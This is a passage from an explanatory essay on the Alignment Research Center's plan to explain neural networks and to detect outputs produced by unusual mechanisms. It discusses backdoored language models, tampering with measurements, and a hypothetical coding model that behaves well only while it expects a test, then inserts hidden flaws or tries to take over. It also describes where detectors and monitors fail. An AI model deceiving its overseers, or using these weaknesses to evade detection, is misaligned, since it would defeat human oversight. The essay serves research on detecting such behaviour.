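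3. *Work out what the part does.* As with the songbirds, an effect on behaviour is not enough. Researchers need interventions for which rival accounts of the part's job predict different results.
4. *Work out how the parts depend on one another.* In mice that have to wait before making a movement, activity on both sides of a motor area predicts the movement. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the wait ended. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and restore the other.
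5. *Look for what stays constant.* Researchers should repeat the analysis across training runs, tasks and models. If the individual parts change while the algorithm stays the same, the algorithm is the better unit, and the process starts again from there.

These steps would expose several of the mistakes above. The false carrying variable fails at step 2, because the model adds almost as well without it. The mouse experiment shows how to identify two pathways that can substitute for each other, as the two copied inputs can. But the steps cannot eliminate a rival explanation that nobody has thought of, so an explanation that passes all five may not be the only one.

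### When a unique mechanism is necessary

Someone who only wants to predict a model's answers on familiar inputs can use any explanation that predicts them well. For example, all 45,500 interpretations of the XOR circuits give the right outputs. Similarly, someone who wants to change one answer can use any method that works, such as intervening on any of Yavuz's sufficient subsets to change "Scar" to "Simba".

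Removing an ability is harder because, if two pathways can each produce an answer, disabling one may have no effect. An engineer therefore has to know about both. She can leave other questions open, such as whether a neuron counts as an AND gate or an OR gate, if the answer doesn't affect which parts she has to disable.

Predictions about unfamiliar inputs are risky as long as rival explanations disagree about those inputs. The vault's owner had a hypothesis that fitted every ordinary day but failed on the day of the theft. She has to rule out hypotheses like that one, but it doesn't matter to her which neurons encode the answer.

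A claim about how a model actually reaches its answers requires the most evidence. If a company says that its model does not consider an applicant's gender, finding one circuit that seems faithful and does not use gender is weak evidence, because another circuit in the same model may use it. The evidence has to rule out every explanation in which gender plays a part, but it does not have to single out one of the explanations that remain.

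## Can explanations be found automatically?

Ruling out every explanation in which an applicant's gender plays a part requires searching for all of them. Nobody can do that by hand in a network with billions of weights, so a program would have to do most of the searching. Researchers disagree about what this would cost. ARC is betting that explaining a behaviour need not cost much more than training the model. If it cost a thousand times as much, the developer of a $100 million model would need $100 billion to explain one of its behaviours, and so would never do it.

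### What programs search for today

Programs already do a lot of the searching in interpretability, but people still supply whatever the program cannot score.

| Search | What the program looks for | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' pruning | A small set of units that keeps the error on a task below a limit | Choose the task and work out what each unit does |
| Distributed alignment search | A rotation under which swaps have the effects that an algorithm predicts | Propose the algorithm |
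| Tigges and colleagues' AI agents | A description that lets a judge tell which passages activate a neuron | Work out how the neurons combine to produce a behaviour |
| Karvonen and colleagues' investigator | Changes to a prompt that change the answer | Allow for explanations that are partly wrong |

Automated circuit search finds where a computation happens in a network, but not what the computation does. Language-model agents that run experiments and write up hypotheses can do some of this interpretation, but so far only for one neuron or one prompt at a time.

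Faster searching also makes a weak test less reliable, because a program that tries a thousand hypotheses has a thousand chances to find one that passes by luck. The flexible maps that matched algorithms to random networks are an extreme case. More capable agents will not fix this unless they also have a better way to score what they find, and ARC starts with that scoring problem.

### Explanation as a search problem

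Paul Christiano made the case for automatic explanation in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022). If researchers had a formal definition of an explanation and a program to check whether a candidate meets it, the search for explanations would have a clear target, though it might still be hard. A computer could try candidates and keep improving the best ones, much as training improves a network's weights.

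Christiano thought this search was the riskiest part of ARC's plan. He also argued that it is less ambitious than most interpretability research, because the explanation doesn't have to be short or readable. Suppose a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling face, and one of its neurons represents whether a person is really there. Finding that neuron is the hard part of any kind of explanation of the prediction. If the network instead represents the person by a complicated function of many neurons, every method has to work out that function. So if ARC's search is hopeless, other approaches probably face serious problems too.

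The simplest reason for optimism would be that explanations are never larger than the models they explain. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. If 175 billion numbers were always enough to explain one of its behaviours, a blind search through all possible explanations would take no longer than a blind search through all possible models. Real training improves a model in small steps, so the argument would also require that a small change to the model never needs a larger change to the explanation.

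An explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid is alive or dead, and a fixed rule updates it according to its eight neighbours. The rule takes about 200 bits to write down. But some regularity on the grid might depend on how a particular pattern of 250 cells behaves, and that pattern takes more bits to describe than the rule does.

Christiano responds that a search can come across such patterns without having to specify them from scratch. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a small example. Scientists watch two cells, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each is alive 0.1% of the time. If the cells were independent, A would be alive and B alive 100 steps later about 0.0001% of the time, but the scientists see this 0.01% of the time, 100 times as often.

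The cause is the *glider*, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square away diagonally every four steps, so it takes 100 steps to travel from A to B. The scientists have trained a model that predicts their observations by filling a grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, and applying the rules. A glider starts at a given position about 0.004% of the time. Adding gliders to the argument raises the predicted rate from 0.0001% to about 0.004%, which is within a factor of three of the true rate.

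At that rate there is about one glider for every 25,000 cells. A model that simulates a large random grid will produce many gliders, and a program that examines a similar number of random cells will also find one. Patterns too rare to turn up in such a search are also too rare to cause much of the correlation. Christiano therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model.

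This argument relies on one favourable example. The same random grid contains many other patterns, and the program must identify the glider as the one that matters. That is computationally feasible for five cells, but may not be for a structure spread across a trained network. Christiano claimed only that the conjecture looked plausible and that he had found no clear counterexample.

### Primes and their impostors

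Someone who cannot explain a model's prediction might still be able to tell its good causes from its bad ones. For example, the vault's owner could use a program that separates plans that protect the diamond from plans that fool the camera, even if the program gave no reasons. Christiano asked whether there is always an efficient way to find such a program when two causes are clearly different. If not, the problem is more than a lack of explanations, because even an owner with a perfect label for every past plan could not always train a program to label the next one.

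His hardest case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is likely to be prime. It picks a number *a*, multiplies *n* copies of *a* together, and divides by *n*. If the remainder is the same as when *a* itself is divided by *n*, the number passes. With *a* = 2:

- For *n* = 7, 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes.
- For *n* = 9, 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8, so 9 fails.
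- For *n* = 561, the remainder is 2, so 561 passes. But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

Every prime passes for every choice of *a*, and so does 561, the smallest *Carmichael number* (a composite number that always passes). A number *n* with no repeated prime factors always passes if, for each prime factor *p*, *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 meets it because its values of *p* − 1, which are 2, 10 and 16, all happen to divide 560. You can't tell from the test's result which of these two mechanisms was at work.

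Suppose an AI system needs a large prime with an extra property that is rare among primes but common among composites. If it tries numbers with that property until one passes the Fermat test, it may well end up with a Carmichael number. Similarly, a system that tries plans until its model predicts that the camera will show the diamond could choose one that doctors the camera, if that is easier than guarding the vault.

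One commenter objected that this is a lack of ability, since a system that has never seen a Carmichael number hasn't learned the difference. Christiano replied that the system can do harm without knowing the difference, because it can correctly predict that a number will pass and choose it for that reason.

Mathematicians have efficient tests that tell Carmichael numbers from primes, and Christiano knew of no example of two mechanisms that nobody can tell apart. But mathematicians didn't find these tests until the 1970s, and there is no known way for a program to derive one from the Fermat test without learning new facts about numbers. A way to tell two mechanisms apart is therefore of little use if finding it is much harder than building the model. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough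 to rule out tampering with the camera.

### The no-coincidence principle

Searching for explanations assumes that they exist. ARC bases this assumption on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find a reason, even if it fell short of a proof.

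In 2025, Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits* with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

For *n* = 5, the circuit has 15-bit inputs, and 1,024 of them end in five zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these has a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output that ends in five zeros. One would expect about 32 such cases, and the chance of none at all is less than 1 in 100 trillion. In general the chance is about

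(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which shrinks extremely fast as *n* grows.

Some circuits do have the property, for obvious reasons. One that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. Neyman's conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind, and that a program can check it. More exactly, there is a checking program that runs in *polynomial time* (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size), such that:

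1. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the program accept the circuit.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim in complexity theory that most experts think is false. NP = coNP would mean that whenever no input to a circuit has some easily checked feature, there is a short proof of this. Requiring only 99% lets the checker accept good reasons that fall short of proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n* with no visible pattern. If we ignore the bits that never change, the expected number of offending cases is only 1, and the chance of none is about 37%. Having none is no longer an outrageous coincidence, so the checker should accept this structure as a sufficient reason, even though most such circuits do have offending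 cases.

Neyman's earlier attempts show how easily a formal version can fail to capture the intended idea. One of them used circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could pass that test by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without any advice about the circuit's structure.

Later work has adapted and strengthened the conjecture without settling it. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version for very wide random networks, which are closer to ARC's interests than reversible circuits, without arguing for or against it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. This makes the conjecture easier to refute, since a counterexample to a stronger form would show that either the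 conjecture or the assumption is false.

The most awkward case for the principle may be the Hadamard conjecture. It states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason and found none. ARC therefore had to believe either that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed the reason.

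Even if Neyman's conjecture is true, it says only that the advice exists. Finding it could take longer than the age of the universe.

### Learning the explanation during training

To be useful, an explanation must also be affordable to find. *Competing with sampling* therefore gives a second version of the matching sampling principle, called "train and explain":

- A training program turns a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, into a trained network.
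- An explaining program turns the same seed into an explanation of that network, in at most a constant multiple of the training time.
- An estimator that uses the explanation must match random sampling on average over seeds and contexts.

If the explaining program takes as long to run as training does, the developer's computing bill doubles, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

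The explaining program gets the seed because the finished weights alone may not be enough to explain the network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, studying them would be no more informative than running the network. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each piece of structure as training adds it.

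Access to the training process also helps when the network has no structure to find. Suppose the training program generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. Nothing inside that network explains why its average is unusual, but an explaining program with access to the selection process can report how the network was chosen. The estimator must accept this report without proof, because there is no short way to prove it. In the 2022 argument, a checker gave the search its target, whereas in the newer version the guarantee comes from accuracy averaged over many training runs.

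"Train and explain" asserts that a suitable explaining program exists for every training program, but gives no method for writing one. ARC's most concrete progress is on its networks with one very wide hidden layer, where it believes a program can learn the weights and, alongside them, the coefficients that make up the explanation. For structure in general, one ARC researcher admits that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial case, and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

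Companies often spend months adapting a model that they trained earlier. If nobody built an explanation during the original training, ARC might have to ask the company to retrain the model from scratch.

### What the search should explain

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left after becoming sceptical that the plan could work. Matolcsi put the chance of full success at roughly zero, while colleagues usually said 10% to 20%. Three of the objections Matolcsi published in 2025 would apply even if ARC had a good formal language for explanations.

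Some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, and the weights contain only the result. Matolcsi calls this an *empirical regularity*, and an explanation has to take it as given. But a careless search could also take as given that the model behaves well whenever it is prompted to. That would hide the cases ARC wants to expose, such as a model that behaves well only because it expects a test.

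A search may also use its limited compute to explain things the model never learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that connects the two facts looks better than one that lists them separately, so the search might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches anything to do with deception. Limiting the search to what the model "knows" does not obviously help, because it is unclear what that would mean for, say, a tiny network that picks the second-largest number.

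Finally, many good explanations refer to someone's goals. People expect to find food in a shop because its competent staff are employed to stock the shelves. An explanation that traced each delivery would be long. But "a competent AI is trying to make the camera show the diamond" explains the camera image equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the image. Matolcsi could not see how ARC would allow harmless explanations of this kind while excluding dangerous ones.

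### Christiano's replies

Christiano answered these objections after returning to ARC in 2026. He said that ARC had changed its mind about empirical regularities. It had once been willing to take some facts about computation as given, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, but now it wants to explain everything that happens inside a computation. For a chess program, it should be possible to deduce how much losing the queen lowers the chance of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out games with the same amount of computation.

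Only facts about data from the outside world would be assumed without explanation, and the search would select for simple ones. For example, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of a model. The claim that the model always behaves well when asked, if treated as a fact about the world's data, is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search would not select it.

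This is a good answer for a network that plays chess or operates in another world with exact rules. For a language model, it depends on separating what the model learned about the world from how the model computes. ARC treats the two differently because training has shaped the weights to produce outputs that people approve of, and may have shaped them to deceive, whereas nobody has shaped how often people ask for homework help in order to deceive. Measuring that frequency is therefore safer than judging the model from a sample of its answers. ARC has not tried this separation on a real case and says it has spent very little time on the details.

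Christiano said that the search no longer has to select which questions to focus on. It should produce one explanation, about as large as the network, that captures everything the network learned. An estimator can then use this explanation to answer typical questions, and work out finer details with more computation. Christiano acknowledged that this change makes the plan look more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. With real data, the search still faces a smaller version of the choice, because it must select which facts about the world to learn. He proposed that it learn whatever it needs to predict how well the model performs.

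Christiano's replies do least to answer the objection about goals. He agreed that if an AI system builds another AI to do its work, ARC's methods would not guarantee that the second one is safe. ARC would offer the first system the same techniques that it offers human researchers. He did not give a rule for how far an explanation may rely on the goals of other people or machines. Without one, an explanation that relies on another agent's goals could leave out the step where things go wrong.

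### The odds

In August 2026, *Returning to ARC* divided the plan into two bets: that everything a computer does has a good explanation, and that finding explanations for neural networks is practical. Christiano thinks the first is very likely and gives the second a chance of "less than 50-50". Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising facts by hand and usually managed to explain them by hand. Training now produces far more complicated things automatically, and ARC hopes that a similar automatic process can explain them.

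The historical record gives more reason to think that explanations exist than that finding them takes little work. Fermat stated the theorem behind his primality test in the seventeenth century, and efficient tests that detect Carmichael numbers came some three hundred years later. If explaining a network took that much more work than training it, the explanation would have no practical use.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. ARC would need to explain trained networks automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot answer. It cannot yet explain even the small AlgZoo networks this way. Christiano says that ARC will give up on a method if the compute it needs grows faster than the compute needed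 for training. If the whole approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

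## Can explanations reveal outputs produced by an unusual mechanism?

If a program could find explanations, the vault's owner could use one without reading it. She wants to know whether today's prediction of a diamond came about in the usual way. ARC calls this task *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It means flagging an output that looks normal but did not come from the mechanism that normally produces such outputs. ARC's procedure has three steps:

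1. Collect *trusted* inputs, such as plans for ordinary days on which the model predicts the diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. Find an explanation, based on the model's weights and the input distribution, of why the model predicts the diamond on these inputs.
3. When the model predicts the diamond for a new plan, check whether the same explanation accounts for this prediction. If it doesn't, flag the plan.

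In the toy vault model, *d* (the diamond is in place) is 1 and *t* (the camera will show a false picture) is 0 on trusted days, so the explanation for the model's prediction of a diamond is that *d* is 1. On the day of the theft, *d* is 0, so the explanation implies an empty vault. The model still predicts a diamond, so something other than *d* must have produced the prediction.

Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, describes the last step as a second prediction. The explanation picks out some features of the activations, and a program uses only those features to predict the model's output on the new input. If they are enough to predict the output, the model produced it by the usual mechanism. Running the whole model would be easier, but its output would be the same whether the diamond is safe or the camera has been doctored.

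The procedure looks for unusual processing, which can occur with an ordinary input and be absent with an unusual one. For example, a plan to repaint the vault may be unlike any trusted plan, but the prediction may still depend on *d*. A plan that looks ordinary may set *t* to 1.

### When the explanation also covers tampering

A program might instead explain the trusted predictions by "*d* or *t* is 1". This condition is true on every trusted day but also on the day of the theft, so the owner gets no warning.

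ARC's conservative version avoids this by testing parts of the explanation. It flags the new output if some part accounts for the trusted outputs by itself but doesn't account for the new one. Here "*d* is 1" is such a part, so the method flags the theft even though the full explanation covers it.

With a more realistic model, no single part would account for everything, so the owner has to allow a small shortfall. Suppose that the explanation attributes the predicted diamonds to three causes, and that she accepts any part of it that covers at least 99% of them:

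| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of predictions |
|---|---|
| It lies untouched | 70% |
| A guard moves it and puts it back | 29.5% |
| The camera shows a false picture | 0.5% |

The explanation may include tampering even if no trusted plan involved any, because the model assigns it a small probability. An explanation that omits tampering still covers 99.5% of the predictions. If a new prediction depends on tampering, this shortened explanation fails and the owner gets an alarm. Without the guard, the explanation would cover only 70.5%, which is not enough, so the guard stays in and a plan that relies on it passes.

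The rule can also flag harmless plans. If 150 harmless causes produced equal shares of the predictions, each would account for about 0.7%. The owner could leave out any one of them, so every plan would raise an alarm. Accepting a shortfall of only 0.1% would fix this, but she could then no longer leave out tampering that accounts for 0.5% of predictions. ARC also suggests having the AI system propose plans that rely on each harmless cause about as often as the trusted plans do.

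The program must not be able to divide the explanation arbitrarily. Otherwise it could always choose "everything except what happens under this plan", which works on every trusted input and fails on the new one. ARC therefore wants the parts to resemble the terms of a sum, so that nobody can choose them to fit a particular case.

### A model that behaves well only under test

The same check could apply to a model that behaves well only while it expects a test. Suppose a coding model has an aim its developers don't want, and works out during training that they will keep using it if it writes good code. Its code varies with the task, but its decision to write good code stays the same, so an explanation of its code on the trusted tasks can treat that decision as fixed.

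A model that normally writes good code might conclude that nobody will check its work and insert a flaw that no reviewer would notice. Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the extreme case, in which a model tries to take over. A crucial part of the explanation for its output is then that it expects to succeed, which it never did during training. An explanation that treats the decision to write good code as fixed would fail on this output, and that failure would alert the developers.

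The alarm would reveal only that the model's bad aim had now led to a different choice. It would not reveal that the model had this aim all along, because the aim was part of the normal mechanism on the trusted tasks. The developers could then stop the model, review the output slowly and train the model on the case. This helps only if they can stop the model in time and stopping it is not itself a disaster.

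### Why unusual activations are not enough

A simpler detector works without explanations. It records the network's activations on trusted inputs and flags any new input that produces activations far from the usual ones. A common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the distance from the trusted average, scaled by the usual spread and adjusted for correlations between activations.

Neyman sees two problems with this. The first is that such a detector, at least in its simple form, gives equal weight to every direction in the activations, although some affect the output far more than others. In a storm, the activations that record the weather may be far from normal without affecting the prediction about the diamond. During the theft, only a few important values may change, and only slightly, so the storm looks more suspicious than the theft.

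The other problem is that the evidence may lie in a nonlinear combination of activations. Neyman mentions the product of three activations as a possible feature. Suppose the activations A, B and C take these values, and the four trusted patterns are equally common:

| Day | A | B | C | A × B × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trusted | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Trusted | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
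| Trusted | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Theft | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

On trusted days, each activation averages 0 and no two are correlated. The Mahalanobis distance is √3 on all five days, so it doesn't distinguish the theft from the trusted days. An explanation based on the product of the activations would. In this small example, comparing the theft with its nearest trusted neighbours would also catch it, but a detector that did this would still be misled by a storm.

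### Tampering with measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), published by Redwood Research, provides a set of tests for detectors. It turns the vault into short Python programs, in which the vault is a list containing an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each carry out a few commands, and then three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector's commands alter the shine reading and the description so that all three measurements pass even though the diamond is gone.

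The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements. They then gave each detector 5,000 trusted programs with no tampering and 20,000 unlabelled programs, 10% of which had all three measurements faked. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random real diamond above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

One of the better techniques used failed tampering. If two measurements pass and the third does not, someone has probably tampered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such mixed results from the model's activations, and the probe also helped find cases where the tampering had worked.

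Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. The paper describes them in one place as close to a probe trained on the true answers and in another as not close. A second dataset consists of stories written by GPT-4 about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditor. The probes beat the baselines there too, but none came near a probe trained on the true answers, which was almost perfect.

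No technique beat the baselines on a dataset about whether a computer program is correct. An incorrect program can still pass its tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers could double the first and pass if the tests are 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The language model was poor at predicting both the test results and whether the programs were correct, so its activations probably contained little information that a detector could use.

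None of these techniques used an explanation of the model. They trained probes on its activations or retrained the model itself.

### Quirky language models

EleutherAI trained language models to answer in two ways. If the prompt mentions Alice, the model answers as accurately as it can. If it mentions Bob, the model follows a faulty rule that often still gives the right answer. The detector is given only Alice's questions in advance and has to pick out Bob's.

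EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that an early detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have reached that score by detecting the name. The researchers therefore made the task harder by giving each character 16 names. They trained detectors on easy questions with four of Alice's names and tested them on hard questions with twelve other names for each character.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared two kinds of evidence. Some detectors used the activations. Others used *attribution patching*, a fast approximation to ablation, to estimate how much each attention head affected the choice between yes and no. A detector could then look for an unusual pattern of effects. These are the average scores of some of the main detectors:

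| Evidence | Scoring method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations | Comparison with nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Estimated effects | Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Estimated effects | Comparison with nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Activations | Quantum entropy, which also uses the unlabelled test questions | 0.94 | 0.79 |

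The estimated effects come closer to an explanation because they exclude activity that doesn't change the answer, which deals with Neyman's complaint about irrelevant directions. But a list of which heads mattered doesn't explain why the model gave its answer, so even these detectors did not use an explanation in ARC's sense. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of them consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

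Results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages do not show. On addition, the best detector was perfect for both models. On questions about whether a city's population exceeds some number, the average over all detectors was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, although Llama had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently. The easy and hard population questions also tended to have opposite answers, which made this task an unusually severe test.

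The estimated effects were sometimes useful where activations failed. They did substantially better than activations for Llama on questions about whether a text is positive or negative. But simply combining the two kinds of evidence did not raise the average score. Features from sparse autoencoders gave almost the same results as raw activations.

Detectors worked well mainly when Alice's and Bob's questions produced clearly different average activations. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results discouraging because a model could develop unusual, practically important behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

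### Testing whether outputs depend on the same weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether trusted examples can account for a new output. They don't use activations. Instead, they test whether the same changes to the weights affect both:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model, favouring changes that leave it accurate on the trusted examples.
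2. Measure how much worse or better each copy does on the trusted examples, and how strongly it still supports the original model's answer on the new input.
3. Flag the new input if the two sets of measurements are only weakly correlated.

Suppose an image classifier labels a new picture "aeroplane". Some of the altered copies will be slightly worse at recognising wings, so they will be less confident about the trusted pictures of aeroplanes. They will also be less confident about the new picture if it got its label because of its wings, but about as confident as the original if it got the label because of a chequerboard pattern in the corner.

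The chequerboard is an example of a *backdoor*, a hidden change that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a *trigger*. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must rely mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting ordinary predictions. If it relied on combinations that do affect them, it would harm the model's accuracy and ordinary testing would probably expose it.

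In tests on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, even when training had disguised the activations.

These results are much better than EleutherAI's, though on different tasks. The method comes closer to ARC's question than activation statistics do, because it tests what an output depends on. But its "explanation" is a correlation, which does not describe the mechanism. In preliminary tests it also picked out unfamiliar images, so it can detect more than backdoors, but such images may be harmless and an alarm may be unwanted.

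### A game between an attacker and a defender

Experiments can only test the backdoors that someone has thought of. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ask when a defender can detect any backdoor at all. They define a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f*.
2. A trigger *x*\* is drawn at random from the distribution.
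3. The attacker builds a second function, *f*\*, that gives the opposite answer to *f* on the trigger but differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and must decide which. She may examine the function's full description.

The random draw is essential. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing *f*, he could make the two cases look identical, and the defender could only guess.

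If the defender has unlimited computing power, her chances of winning depend on how flexible the class of functions is, as measured by its *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every pattern of answers. She can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a billion, her chance of error is one in a million, up to a constant factor.

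She takes random examples of the function's answers, learns a new function from them, and tests it on the suspicious input. She repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. The examples rarely include an input whose answer the attacker changed, so the vote usually gives the original answer. If the vote differs from the answer of the function she received, she reports a backdoor.

This method can take far too long. Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient program can learn a class of functions, an efficient program can also defend it. But they prove that no efficient defence works for logic circuits in general, under some standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker can scramble the circuit so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing at random.

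We therefore probably cannot build a detector that works for every possible network. But ordinary training is unlikely to scramble a network this way, and a defender who knew the secret key used to build the scrambled circuit could easily find the trigger. This supports ARC's plan to build explanations during training.

### Detecting a backdoor from the computation

Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that examines how the tree reached its output. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits of its input, in which each answer determines the next question. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible endings, all inputs are equally likely, and ε is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

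An ending reached after 20 questions applies to only 1 input in 2²⁰, about one in a million. If the trigger took fewer than 20 questions in both *f* and *f*\*, more than 1 in 2⁴⁰ of all inputs would follow the same two paths and get different answers. That would exceed the attacker's limit, so at least one path must have 20 or more questions. A random input has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of following such a long path in *f*, so the long path is almost certainly in *f*\*. The defender counts the questions on the input's path and reports a backdoor if there are 20 or more, without needing to run the tree on any other input.

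Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence, and think such defences may be more useful against deceptive models than defences that learn a new function. Learning produced the deceptive model, so learning again might produce another. The game is an imperfect model of deception, because nobody draws the trigger at random in real training. A deceptive model would instead respond to whatever cues its training had taught it to recognise.

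### False alarms on harmless plans

Suppose no robber appeared on any trusted day, and the model now proposes a plan to trap one. The diamond stays safe, but for a new reason, so the procedure may flag the plan just as it would flag tampering. A new cancer treatment is an even harder case because, if nobody has cured the disease before, there is no normal reason for a cure to work.

ARC replies that the owner should check whether the sensors agree for the usual reason. Suppose the diamond rests on a pressure plate. On trusted days, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. If the trap works, they still agree for this reason, no matter how the diamond was kept safe. If a thief doctors the camera and puts a weight on the plate, they agree for two separate reasons. Similarly, doctors would ask whether the medical tests show a healthy patient for the usual reason, even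 if the treatment works in an unusual way.

The reply works best when a thief has to deceive each sensor separately. A replica that looks and weighs the same as the original would be harder to catch, because both sensors would again respond to a single object. ARC has put the details aside until it has a clearer account of explanations.

Even a low false alarm rate matters when tampering is rare. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 involves tampering, and a detector catches 99% of tampered outputs but also flags 1% of normal ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case it catches.

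### Mechanisms that share their parts

An explanation may also be too coarse to distinguish two mechanisms. Gaperon is a family of language models that switch from English to another language when the input contains a trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used activation patching on models of three sizes to compare the attention heads that respond to the trigger with those that normally represent the output language. It found that the trigger uses the model's existing language circuits. An explanation of French output that refers only to the heads that normally represent French would therefore account for both ordinary French text and a triggered switch.

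A finer explanation could still separate them. The same work located the trigger's representation in the early layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) followed the signal further in the 8-billion-parameter model, whose trigger is nine tokens of Latin. In the middle layers, the signal travels separately from the model's normal representation of language. Language probes therefore still classify the text as English until late in the model, and a detector that looked only for French in the middle layers would miss the signal.

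*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a consistent difference in these models between features that reveal a trigger and features that control the resulting behaviour. A detector can use the revealing features, so it may not need to find what causes the switch, although engineers would need the controlling features to remove the backdoor.

Other backdoors use a more separate mechanism. *SafeSeek* (2026) studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that makes it refuse requests. Removing a circuit that made up 0.42% of the model cut the trigger's success rate on unfamiliar data from 100% to 0.4%. The difference may arise because fine-tuning added this backdoor to an already trained model, whereas Gaperon learned its triggers during its original training. The behaviours and methods also differed, so these results don't show which kind of backdoor is more typical.

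ARC's conservative rule is partly a reply to this objection. It doesn't matter if a coarse explanation covers both mechanisms, as long as the search also finds a finer one that covers the trusted outputs and fails to cover the new output. Critics worry that every available explanation might rely on a concept that matches "the diamond stays put" on trusted days and something else during a theft. ARC has asked for a concrete example and doubts that one exists, but neither side can test this properly without a formal definition of an explanation.

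### Deciding when two mechanisms differ

Erik acknowledges that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted definition, and says that finding a definition is arguably the biggest part of the problem. The mechanisms *d* and *t* are clearly different in the toy vault, but people might disagree about whether two kinds of object tracking in a large network count as one mechanism or two.

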